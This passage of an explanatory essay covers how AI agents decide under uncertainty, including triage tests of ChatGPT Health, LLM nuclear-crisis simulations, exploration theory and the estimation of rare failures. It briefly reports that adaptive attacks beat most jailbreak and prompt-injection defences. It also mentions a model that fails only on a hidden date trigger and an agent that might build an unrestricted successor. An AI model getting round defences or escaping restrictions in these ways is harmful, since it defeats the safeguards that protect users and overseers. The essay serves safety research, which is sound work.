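where t is the number of questions so far and n is the number that went to that helper. Suppose A has failed its only question and B has answered five of nine correctly. A scores 0 + 1.52 and B scores 0.56 + 0.51, so the rule tries A again.

In 30 runs each, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 tended to send nearly all the questions to one helper, often the wrong one. GPT-5 explored somewhat more than the other two in tests with different success rates, but still often settled early. The experiment did not compare the same model with and without reasoning, so it can't show whether reasoning helps.

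In a version where one helper was right 60 per cent of the time and the other 40 per cent, Qwen ended up favouring the worse helper in 50 per cent of runs. Putting the formula in the prompt lowered this to 23 per cent, and giving the model the calculated scores lowered it to zero. The small model could follow the rule but not reliably calculate it, so an outside program helped here, as it did with abstention thresholds. Exploration is harder to justify when errors are grave, because a hospital that explores must give some patients the treatment that currently looks worse.

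### Lessons from bad luck

Some AI agents write themselves a lesson after each task and read it before the next one. A good decision can fail by chance, and a lesson from that failure may lead to a bad decision. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested this with 11 models and 256 invented office tasks. Each task had two tools. Over at least 180 past runs, one had worked 80 to 93 per cent of the time and the other 50 to 70 per cent.

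A scripted agent used one of the tools, and the experiment assigned a success or a temporary error. A model wrote a lesson from that run. The same model then started afresh with the full record, the latest result and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run. One more failure barely lowers a tool's success rate. With 216 successes in 240 runs, for example, the rate drops from 90 to 89.6 per cent, so the better tool always still had the higher rate.

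After the better tool failed by chance, the models chose the worse one in 11.6 per cent of cases when given the lesson from that failure, and in 0.4 per cent when given an irrelevant note. If the tools work 90 and 60 per cent of the time, each such switch raises the chance of failure from 10 to 40 per cent. When the worse tool succeeded by chance, the lesson had almost no effect. The models chose that tool 0.4 per cent of the time with the lesson and 0.3 per cent with the irrelevant note.

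A recent failure might mean that a tool has broken, so switching isn't always a clear mistake. In half of the tasks, the record included a statement that failures were independent one-off events. The lesson raised the rate of bad choices by about 4 percentage points in those tasks, compared with 18 in the tasks without the statement. Even without the statement, the lesson gave the model no new evidence, and models with the irrelevant note rarely switched after the same failure.

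Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool after the better one failed, with either the lesson or the irrelevant note. The table shows how often four of the other models did. The second column of figures is for a neutral instruction that also let the model say that nothing needed to change. The third is for lessons written under an instruction to judge the decision only by what was known beforehand.

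| Model | Ordinary lesson | Neutral instruction | Judge by prior knowledge | Irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 6.6% | 33.1% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 3.1% | 16.0% | 0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 18.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |

In one lesson that Nakayashiki quotes, Claude Opus 5.5 attributed a single failure to normal variation. The three quoted lessons that led a model to the worse tool all contain advice to switch tools after an error within a run. The model then applied that advice to its first choice in the next run. The ordinary instruction for failures was to provide recovery procedures, which may have encouraged such advice. An agent that learns from its own failures may therefore need a rule about what counts as a lesson, as well as an accurate record.

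### Missed emergencies in ChatGPT Health

Triage sorts patients by how urgently they need care. Under-triage rates a case as less urgent than it is, and over-triage rates it as more urgent. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's consumer service ChatGPT Health in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, published in *Nature Medicine*. They wrote 60 patient descriptions, each in 16 versions that varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to care, and whether the text included a remark that might sway the answer, such as false reassurance. The service had to choose between home care, a doctor within weeks, a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and the emergency department.

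Three physicians classified each description separately and then agreed on an answer, with clinical guidelines as support. For half of the descriptions, they accepted either of two neighbouring levels as correct. The next table covers the descriptions with a single correct level, plus four textbook emergencies that the researchers added later.

| Correct level | Answers | Under-triaged | Over-triaged |
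|---|---|---|---|
| Home care | 128 | not possible | 64.8% |
| Doctor within weeks | 128 | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| Doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Emergency (asthma attack, diabetic ketoacidosis) | 64 | 51.6% | not possible |
| Emergency (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis, aortic dissection) | 128 | 0% | not possible |

The figure of 51.6 per cent comes from only two conditions. The service under-triaged the asthma attack in 28 of 32 answers, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, in 5 of 32. Adding the four textbook emergencies would lower the rate to 17 per cent. Neither figure estimates how often the service misses emergencies in general, because both depend on which conditions the researchers picked. One of the study's reviewers also pointed out in the published peer review file that the 960 answers aren't 960 independent tests if the 16 versions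 of a case hardly change the result.

Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the service favours the middle levels because training data contain few extreme cases. But the scale also produces part of this pattern. Errors can only be too high for home-care patients and too low for emergencies, so even random errors would move answers towards the middle.

In one of the ketoacidosis errors, the service wrote that the results best fitted early or mild ketoacidosis but still advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, so missing medical knowledge doesn't explain these errors well. All five occurred when the description included laboratory results and vital signs. Without them, the service sent the patient to the emergency department every time. Its explanations mentioned reassuring signs, such as a patient who was alert and could sip fluids, or an asthma patient who could speak in full sentences.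 This suggests that the service used a shortcut, judging urgency by how ill the patient seemed at the time rather than how quickly the condition could get worse, but the explanations are weak evidence of what caused the advice.

A different weighing of harms could also explain the results. If the service treats a needless doctor's appointment as a minor harm and a needless emergency visit as a very serious one, it will send many healthy people to a doctor but only obvious emergencies to hospital. Researchers could test whether this or a shortcut explains the results by asking the service for the probability of serious harm and then varying the stated harm of a needless visit.

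Remarks that could sway the advice had a measurable effect in borderline cases. The advice differed from the baseline in 13.3 per cent of answers with such a remark and 3.3 per cent of those without one. Still, 96 per cent of all borderline answers stayed within the triage levels the physicians accepted. The remarks had no clear effect on under-triage in cases with one correct level, and neither did race or sex.

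A notice offering crisis help appeared much less predictably. For a patient with suicidal thoughts and a method in mind, the notice appeared in all 16 answers when the description left out laboratory results and vital signs, and in none when it included them. For another suicidal patient, the notice appeared in 7 of 16 answers without these results and in all 16 with them. Weighing the harms could not easily justify both patterns.

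### Real patients and clinicians' own disagreements

Researchers who test models on real hospital records don't have to invent cases, but they still need a standard to compare the models' answers with. Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, gave seven models the records of 39,375 emergency patients at a hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece. Their standard was the urgency level, from 1 to 5, that one of 25 physicians had assigned when the patient arrived, sometimes after asking a senior colleague.

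Weighted kappa measures agreement, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, and counts large disagreements more heavily. The best model, DeepSeek v3.1, scored 0.47. GPT-5 scored 0.26 in its reasoning mode and 0.18 in its instant mode, so reasoning was associated with slightly better agreement, but not enough to offset other differences between models. All seven models tended to over-triage.

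Models that were cautious about urgency were not always cautious about admission. GPT-5's instant mode identified fewer than a quarter of the patients the physicians admitted. Claude Sonnet 4 identified about 75 per cent of them and correctly excluded about 76 per cent of those who went home. Qwen 3 identified 79 per cent of the admitted patients but correctly excluded only 57 per cent of the others. Claude's errors are more evenly balanced, but a hospital might prefer Qwen's if a missed admission is much worse than an unnecessary one.

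Nedos and colleagues didn't follow the patients afterwards, so nobody can tell whether the physician or the model was right when they disagreed. Clinicians disagree with each other too. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, nurses gave the same triage level as physicians for only 53.1 per cent of children, compared with 76.1 per cent for ChatGPT-4o and 47.0 per cent for Grok 3. The physicians' levels were also judgements, so the nurses weren't necessarily wrong when they differed. But these results show that a model's disagreement rate means little without a human rate for the same patients.

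Researchers have tried to improve the standard in two ways. For *Performance of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for non-critical triage support*, two experienced emergency physicians rechecked 50 of the nurses' decisions without seeing the original levels, and a third settled any differences. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* (Wong and Wong, 2026) compared a model's urgency levels with both expert consensus and how severe the illness turned out to be. Outcomes can expose a mistake that all the experts share. But a patient who recovers after going home may just have been lucky, so judging single decisions by outcome risks the error Nakayashiki's agents made.

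### From written cases to actual care

The format of a test can create errors or hide them. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) criticises the ChatGPT Health study for making the service answer with a single letter and without asking questions. A real user could answer such questions, for example about how a patient's breathing had changed in the past hour. The critique also cites work on open models in which internal features linked to medical content were active while the model read the case but inactive when it chose a letter. It concludes that researchers should measure the effect of the format itself, but doesn't claim that natural conversation would fix the errors.

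Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that their error rates are probably a lower limit, because real users give less complete and less orderly information. That is plausible when a user leaves out a symptom, but the true rate could be lower than theirs if the service asks about it. In their reply to the reviewers, they accept that only tests with real messages can settle the size and direction of the difference, and they had no data on actual use.

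Harm also depends on whether people follow the advice. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review that isn't limited to language models, found under-triage rates of 2 to 17.2 per cent and over-triage rates of 8 to 29 per cent. The lowest under-triage rate may be due to a stricter definition that counted only harmful cases. In one reviewed study, 53 per cent of patients the tool classed as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. In another, 60 per cent of over-triaged users intended to follow the advice.

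None of the studies in the review reported a serious adverse event caused by the tools. This is mildly reassuring, but a few hundred assessments can easily miss a rare death. Sumant Ranji, a hospital physician at the University of California, San Francisco, argues in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* that performance in real triage is the decisive test, and that human clinicians are currently better at it. Written cases can reveal faults worth fixing, such as the response to the asthma attack, but not how often those faults will harm someone.

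### Simulated nuclear crises

No guideline determines the right answer in a military crisis, and there are too few recorded cases to learn from. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in a simulated nuclear crisis. No model chose to accommodate the other side or withdraw, even under severe pressure, though they sometimes reduced the level of violence. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. All-out nuclear attacks were rare but occurred, and the moral taboo against nuclear weapons did not stop the models from escalating.

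The study compares the models' behaviour with theories of how leaders act in crises, such as Thomas Schelling's work on commitment and Robert Jervis's on misperception. These theories can show whether a move makes strategic sense, but whether it is right depends on how bad a war would be and how likely the other side is to back down.

A simplified crisis shows how much these two quantities matter. Each side either stands firm or yields. Yielding to a firm opponent loses 10, and standing firm against one that yields gains 10. If both yield, neither gains or loses, and if both stand firm, a war costs each side W. If p is the probability that the opponent stands firm, standing firm is better when

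10 × (1 − p) − W × p > −10 × p, which means p < 10 / W.

A leader should stand firm only if the chance that the opponent will also stand firm is below 1 per cent when W = 1,000, or below 50 per cent when W = 20. Against an opponent that never yields, standing firm is right only if war is less bad than yielding. Refusing to withdraw is not always a mistake, because a real crisis has more rounds and more options, and yielding once may invite further demands.

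The models' refusal to withdraw could therefore have several causes. They may treat a war in a text game as a small loss, expect the other side to back down, or follow a shortcut of answering pressure with pressure. A lack of strategic knowledge seems less likely, since the study found that the models reasoned in sophisticated ways about their opponents. Asking each model for p and stating W in the prompt would help distinguish these causes, much as the experiments with stated penalties distinguished poor calibration from a failure to act on beliefs. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends this kind of testing to proliferation and arms control, where the right choice also depends on contested judgements about risk.

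To show that models escalate more than people would, researchers need people to play the same roles with the same options. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) made such a comparison on a much milder task, using 764 people and copies of an older model, Llama-3.3-70B. Players chose among nine places to look for food, where better food meant a higher risk of a predator attack.

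When they played in pairs, both the people and the copies of the model moved towards their partner's choices. People also adjusted to their partner's latest move, but the copies did not measurably do so. People and models can therefore behave similarly on average but respond differently to the other side's last move, and in a crisis that response may decide whether the conflict grows.

The description of the player's character also had a large effect. In the solo rounds, the predator caught copies with a cautious character 14.5 per cent of the time, copies with no character description 23.8 per cent of the time, and copies with a bold character 58.1 per cent of the time. It caught people 32.7 per cent of the time. If a few lines of text can change risk-taking this much, a crisis simulation with one description of each leader is weak evidence of how the same model would behave as a cautious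 adviser. Researchers would need to repeat the simulation with several descriptions of each role, and with human players who received the same descriptions.

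## Judging heuristics by results when errors are rare or irreversible

In a crisis, there may be no way to tell which move was right. A developer could instead judge a decision procedure by its results over many decisions, without knowing the right answer to any of them. Theorists have proved that agents with limited computing power can meet several standards of this kind. But the proofs mostly assume that the agent can learn from its mistakes and carry on, so they offer little protection against a mistake it can't recover from.

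### Vanishing regret

A procedure has vanishing regret if its average shortfall per decision, compared with the best rule in a given set, goes to zero as the decisions add up. A standard algorithm called Hedge achieves this for any finite set of rules. It starts by giving every rule the same weight. After each decision it multiplies each rule's weight by e^(−η × loss), where η sets how fast it learns, so rules that did badly lose influence. It then picks a rule for the next decision at random, in proportion to the weights. If each loss is between 0 and 1, there are K rules and η is well chosen, the expected total regret after T decisions is at most

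√(T × ln K / 2).

With ten rules, the bound is about 107 after 10,000 decisions and 1,073 after a million, so the average per decision falls from 0.011 to 0.001. The bound holds even if an opponent chooses the cases.

But if a loss of 1 is a catastrophe, the bound allows about 107 more catastrophes in 10,000 decisions than the best rule would cause. Regret is also calculated only from the situations the agent actually meets. If the controller of the chemical plant destroys it on the first day, no rule can achieve anything afterwards, so the controller's regret stops growing and its average regret goes to zero. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) object that such a measure counts an agent as successful once it is in a hopeless state.

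### Logical induction

Logical induction is a standard for the probabilities an agent gives to claims it could settle by calculation but hasn't yet, such as whether a 500-digit number is prime. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced it in *Logical Induction* (2016). They treat the agent's probability for a claim as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true. The agent meets the standard if no efficient program can make unlimited profits by buying and selling these tickets while risking only a limited amount.

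Suppose a quick program can list true claims that each take a long time to prove, and the agent keeps pricing them at 60 cents. A trader can buy one ticket, wait for the proof, make 40 cents and buy the next. The trader never risks more than 60 cents, but its total profit has no limit. To meet the standard, the agent has to raise its prices for such claims towards $1. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) applies the same reasoning to any pattern that an efficient program can find, because a trader could exploit prices that never reflected the pattern.

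A computer can in principle produce such prices. For any trader, there are prices at which it won't trade. The algorithm combines the traders into one large trader, adding more of them each day, and sets prices that this combined trader can't exploit.

The standard still allows a trader to make any finite profit, so it allows any finite number of bad prices. An agent could give a fatal reactor fault a probability of 0.001 when the evidence supports 0.9. This mistake loses less than a dollar per ticket in the market, and the agent can still meet the standard if its later prices are good enough. But if the fault occurs, the agent may not get to set any later prices.

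### Bounded inductive rationality

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies a similar idea to choices. In one example, a version of Savage's bet on a remote digit of π, an agent can take 0.6 for certain or a payment equal to the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit, which is 0 or 1. If the agent can't predict such digits better than chance, it seems rational to take the 0.6.

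Their theory is about an agent that faces a long series of such choices. In each round, the agent picks an option and estimates its reward. It also has a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent is rational in their sense if it meets two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it gets.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent keeps testing it by following its advice. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall further and further short of the promises.

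Together these conditions make the agent follow good advice. Suppose one hypothesis always recommends the certain payment and correctly predicts its amount. Because the predictions are always right, the agent can't keep rejecting the hypothesis, and the agent's own estimates must eventually be at least as high as the payment. Those estimates can't exceed the agent's rewards on average, so it must earn at least that much too. In general, if an efficient program can identify an option that pays at least a certain amount, the agent's average reward will eventually be at least that high.

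Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by holding an auction in every round. The hypothesis with the highest bid decides what the agent does, pays its bid and collects the reward. No hypothesis can bid more than it owns, so one whose rewards keep falling short of its bids runs out of money. But each hypothesis also receives a small allowance, for example 1/n in round n for the first one on the list. If this hypothesis has nothing left after round n and must outbid a reliable one that bids 0.6, it will have saved enough by about round 1.8n. The agent therefore tests a bad hypothesis less and less often, but never stops testing it.

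This standard can conflict with vanishing regret. Suppose a safe option always pays 0.5, while a risky one pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the safe option in that round and 0 otherwise. An agent that always plays safe earns 0.5 per round, but always taking the risky option would seem to have earned 1, so the agent's regret is 0.5 per round. An agent that alternates between the two options lowers its regret to 0.25, but it also earns only 0.25 per round on average. Oesterheld and colleagues' agent learns to play safe nearly all the time, which is clearly the better result despite the higher regret.

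But the agent described by Oesterheld and colleagues is no safer when errors are irreversible. If a hypothesis recommends disabling the plant's relief valve and predicts a reward of 1, an agent that expects less than 1 has to test it repeatedly. They also leave out the effects of a choice on later rounds, so their agent learns to get the highest reward in the present round, and they guarantee its good behaviour only in the limit.

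### Two doors and no clue

The simplest case in which these guarantees fail is a choice between two doors. The agent earns 1 in every later round if it picks one door and 0 forever if it picks the other. It can't look behind the doors before choosing, and nothing in its experience suggests which one leads to 0.

Let q be the probability that the agent's procedure picks the left door. The chance of ruin is q if the left door is fatal and 1 − q if the right door is. At least one of these is 50 per cent or more, so every procedure has at least an even chance of ruin in one of the two worlds. If choosing the door takes the first round, a ruined agent gets T − 1 less reward over T rounds than an agent that knew the safe door. The expected regret in the worse world is therefore at least (T − 1)/2, and the average regret per round doesn't go to zero as T grows. Thinking longer doesn't help, because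 no calculation can reveal which door is safe.

Plaut and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem and use it to classify earlier work. Most researchers avoid the problem by assuming every error is recoverable, or that someone resets the agent after each attempt. Others give the agent enough knowledge in advance, such as a policy that is certain to be safe. A few let the agent ask for help.

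### Why thorough exploration ends in ruin

A weaker goal is for the agent to eventually do as well as it can from wherever it ends up. An agent is asymptotically optimal if it achieves this in every environment that a computer could simulate. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, show that even this goal is dangerous. They prove that if no course of action in the real environment leads to nearly maximal reward forever, such an agent will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or lose the ability to bring about its own destruction. They call the second outcome incapacitation, and compare it to a hospital keeping pens away from patients at risk of harming themselves.

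The proof starts with an agent that has tried a dangerous plan ten times. The agent can't rule out an environment that matches everything it has seen so far but gives maximal reward forever after the eleventh try. Because it has to do well in every computable environment, it must try the plan again, and the same argument applies after every later try. If each try has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 5,000 tries is at most 0.7 per cent, and that chance falls towards zero as the tries continue.

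One of the researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly by jumping from high enough. He never tested it, but it bothered him that he might be missing out. A Bayesian agent can also leave such a question open instead of trying everything, though it may miss a large reward. In one of Cohen and colleagues' examples, a familiar action always pays 0.5, and another might start paying 1 at some unknown time or might never pay anything. The agent first thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the second action will never pay, and trying it at once is worth 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying it. If that try pays nothing and another at step 100 also pays nothing, the chance that the action will never pay rises to 102 in 103. Another try is then worth at most about 0.455, less than the 0.5 from the familiar action, so the agent stops exploring.

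The theorem doesn't predict when an agent will come to harm, and no practical system is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. The theorem applies to an ideal that designers might otherwise try to approximate, and in this case a closer approximation would be more dangerous.

### Asking a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a pilot or a surgeon. The agent is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn more from watching the mentor. They prove that the agent's performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, while the probability of handing over control goes to zero. The mentor has to be safe but doesn't need to be an expert.

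Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, ask how often an agent needs help to avoid a catastrophe. In their model, the payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding it in every round. The agent never sees a payoff and learns only by asking a mentor what the mentor would do. Regret is the mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe in every round minus the agent's.

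The first result is negative. If the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help goes to zero, then in the worst case its regret goes to 1, meaning that the mentor is certain to survive and the agent almost certainly doesn't. For example, suppose situations fall evenly into 10,000 groups, and knowing the right action in one group doesn't help with the others. A wrong action causes a catastrophe 1 time in 40,000 on average. If the agent asks for help 1,000 times in a million rounds, it has to guess in at least 90 per cent of the rounds, and about half of those guesses are wrong. The chance of surviving all of these roughly 450,000 wrong actions is about 1 in 77,000.

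The result changes if the mentor's policy belongs to a known set of policies that is simple enough, in a technical sense, to learn. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm runs Hedge over the possible policies and checks with the mentor at random times. It also asks for help whenever it is about to take an action that the mentor has not taken in a similar enough earlier situation. Hedge limits the number of wrong actions. The similarity check limits the harm from each if, as they assume, an action the mentor chose in a similar situation is nearly as safe in the current one. Both the agent's total regret and the share of rounds in which it asks for help go to zero as the series gets longer.

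The 2025 study extends this to agents that must also earn high rewards in an environment where some changes are permanent. It compares the agent and the mentor in separate runs from the same start, so an agent that picks the fatal door gets no credit for doing its best afterwards. If a situation has n relevant dimensions, both the regret and the number of questions over T rounds grow at most roughly in proportion to

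T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2)).

This grows more slowly than T, but only slightly more slowly when n is large. Ignoring constants and logarithms, over a million rounds it is about 3 per cent of T with one dimension, 53 per cent with ten and 93 per cent with a hundred. Reducing it to 1 per cent would take 10⁸ rounds with one dimension and 10⁴⁴ with ten. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They suggest that existing data could reduce the number of questions, since the agent would no longer have to learn everything from the mentor.

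The algorithm also must measure perfectly how similar two situations are, a difficulty it shares with Dewey's proposal that a system should recognise unfamiliar cases. Low regret is worthless if the mentor is often wrong. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications that have no reliably safe mentor.

### Making the agent afraid of novelty

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, get much the same result without measuring similarity. Their agent receives rewards between 0 and 1, but initially assigns some probability to rewards as low as −L, where L is a large number. After a long run of good rewards, it has much more to lose than to gain from trying anything new. When its expected future reward falls to −1 or below, it hands control to a mentor. If L = 999, a 0.2 per cent chance that all future rewards will be −999 is enough to trigger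 this. The agent also follows a mentor at random times, with decreasing frequency, to learn.

They prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its best mentor in all but a vanishing share of rounds. They also prove that its own optimisation will never cause an event that a short enough program can recognise unless one of the mentors has already caused it. For an event whose shortest description is K bits long, L has to be at least 2^(K + C), where C is a fixed constant. Protecting against an event that takes ten more bits to describe therefore requires an L about 1,000 times as large. The largest terms in their bound on the agent's performance grow with the square of L, so the bound becomes about a million times weaker.

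No computer can run this agent exactly. It is also as cautious about a new cure as about a new accident, so it can't achieve anything simple to describe that its mentors have never achieved. Ebtekar and Cohen add that the agent might build a successor without the same restriction, which a mentor might be unable to stop. As with the plant's fallback valve, the agent has to hand over control while the situation can still be saved.

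### Whether good results can justify a heuristic

Relying on any of these guarantees means judging a procedure by its results. In *Winning isn't enough*, Jesse Clifton and Anthony DiGiovanni, who work on AI safety, argue that results can justify a way of making decisions only when combined with further principles.

One possible meaning of "winning" is never choosing a series of acts that is certain to leave the agent worse off than another series would. But an agent can meet this condition with almost any starting beliefs, including absurd ones. It can even meet it without precise probabilities, by using a rule that determines which plans are permissible and then picking one of them.

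Winning could also mean that results become good in the long run, as with vanishing regret or logical induction. Clifton and DiGiovanni reply that people deciding how to make advanced AI safe don't get unlimited attempts, because some outcomes are permanent. They also can't directly observe the results they care about most, such as whether a measure prevents a catastrophe decades later. They see only substitutes, and need some reason to think these are a good guide.

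A third possible reason to trust a heuristic is its good record, but a good record supports it only if whatever made it work before still applies. Going with one's gut, for example, may work for judging people and fail for picking shares. The belief that the heuristic will keep working needs support too, and if that support is another good record, the same question arises. Clifton and DiGiovanni conclude that the justification has to end in principles people accept for reasons other than past success, such as Occam's razor, which gives more weight to simpler hypotheses. They also reject the idea that a decision rule is right because it recommends what already seemed sensible, at least for anyone who thinks acts should be judged by their consequences.

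A commenter on the post objected that people keep these principles because they work, and would drop Occam's razor if it regularly led them to false conclusions. That may well be true, but the justification is still circular. As Eliezer Yudkowsky has pointed out, the hypothesis that Occam's razor worked until yesterday and will now stop working fits the record equally well. We use the razor again when we reject that hypothesis for being more complicated.

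This hardly matters for a system that recommends films, because a bad assumption soon shows up in the results. It matters more for the plant, where ten thousand safe days are consistent both with the controller being safe and with it failing the first time a certain valve sticks. Once an engineer has an idea of how the system could fail, she can still get useful results by testing for it, for example by making the valve stick. Clifton and DiGiovanni prefer to suspend judgement when their principles don't settle a question. They admit that this may leave them with no idea which acts do good in the long run, so it is little help to someone who has to decide whether to switch the controller on.

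### What a clean test record proves

Even if future cases are just like the tests, a record without failures only puts an upper limit on the failure rate. If a system fails with probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. After n trials without a failure, we can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. A thousand such trials support a limit of 0.3 per cent, and a limit of one in a million requires three million. If one failure occurs, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and a limit of one in a million requires about 4.7 million trials.

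A failure rate of one in a million may still be too high for a system that makes millions of decisions. Suppose a developer wants 95 per cent confidence that the expected number of failures over the system's whole use is below 0.01. The developer then needs 300 trials without a failure for every time the system will be used. A plant controller that makes one decision a minute makes about 526,000 a year, so one year of operation would require about 158 million trials.

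Software can run many trials at once, but the trials have to be independent. If three million prompts consist of 1,000 cases, each worded 3,000 ways, and the wording rarely changes the result, the evidence is closer to that of 1,000 trials. The trials also have to resemble actual use, which nobody can guarantee when people start using the system differently or when the system can detect that it is being tested.

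### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces the number of trials needed by testing dangerous cases more often than they occur. The developer then weights each result to correct for the oversampling, as in utility-weighted sampling.

Suppose the plant's controller can fail only when two sensors disagree, which happens in 1 case in 100,000, and it fails in 10 per cent of those cases. Its overall failure rate is one in a million. A developer who runs 1,000 tests with disagreeing sensors will see about 100 failures and estimate the overall rate at 0.1 × 0.00001, or one in a million, with a 95 per cent margin of error of about 0.2 in a million. Ordinary testing would probably need millions of trials to find one failure.

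Importance sampling reduces the number of tests needed only if the developer knows where the failures are, and it can't rule out failures elsewhere. If the controller also fails in 1 of every 10,000 cases where the sensors agree, these tests will miss those failures, and the estimate will be about 100 times too low. The developer could use half the tests for ordinary cases, but 500 trials without a failure would only show that the failure rate there is below 0.6 per cent.

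In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton used importance sampling to estimate how often small language models would produce outputs too rare to find by ordinary sampling. They compared it with a method that fits a probability distribution to a model's internal values and extrapolates to the rare output. Importance sampling was more accurate, and both did better than ordinary sampling. But Wu and Hilton knew the exact distribution of the inputs, and nobody can specify that for what the public will type into a chatbot.

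### Adversarial search

Developers can also search for inputs that make a system fail, by hand or with an optimising program. Finding one proves that the failure is possible, but doesn't show how often it would happen in ordinary use, since users might never type that input by accident. But if a malicious user can find the same input, they can cause the failure deliberately, however rare it would otherwise be.

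A search that finds no errors is much weaker evidence than one that finds some, because a better search might succeed. In 2025 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues examined 12 defences meant to stop language models from giving harmful answers or obeying hidden instructions. For most of these defences, the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence and searched harder, the attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. The low success rates first reported were therefore due largely to weak attacks.

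### Extrapolating from the most extreme cases

Another method uses near misses. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can lead to a safe answer one time and a harmful one the next. Researchers can estimate the probability of a harmful answer for each test query, even if no harmful answer appears in the test. They then measure how the highest probability rises as they add queries, and extrapolate to the number of queries expected in actual use.

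Suppose the query most likely to produce a harmful answer typically has a 1 in a million chance of doing so among 100 queries, 1 in 100,000 among 1,000, and 1 in 10,000 among 10,000. If the trend continues, that chance will reach about 1 in 10 among ten million queries. A developer who samples one answer to each of 10,000 test queries has well under a 1 per cent chance of seeing a harmful answer, but ten million users who send one query each should see one or two in total.

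In 2025 Erik Jones and colleagues applied this idea to language models, to forecast behaviour such as helping with dangerous chemistry or seeking power. They found that the highest probabilities of such behaviour rose predictably with the number of queries, which let them forecast risks for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. Such forecasts can warn a developer of failures that never appeared in testing.

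The forecast assumes that the trend continues beyond the data, which is most doubtful for failures with a separate cause. If a model behaves badly only when a query contains a certain date, and no test query contains it, the highest probabilities in the test can't be used to predict that failure. After release, users may also learn from each other which queries work, making dangerous ones much more common. The method also needs many cases that come measurably close to failure, and a controller that works perfectly until a valve sticks produces no near misses to extrapolate from.
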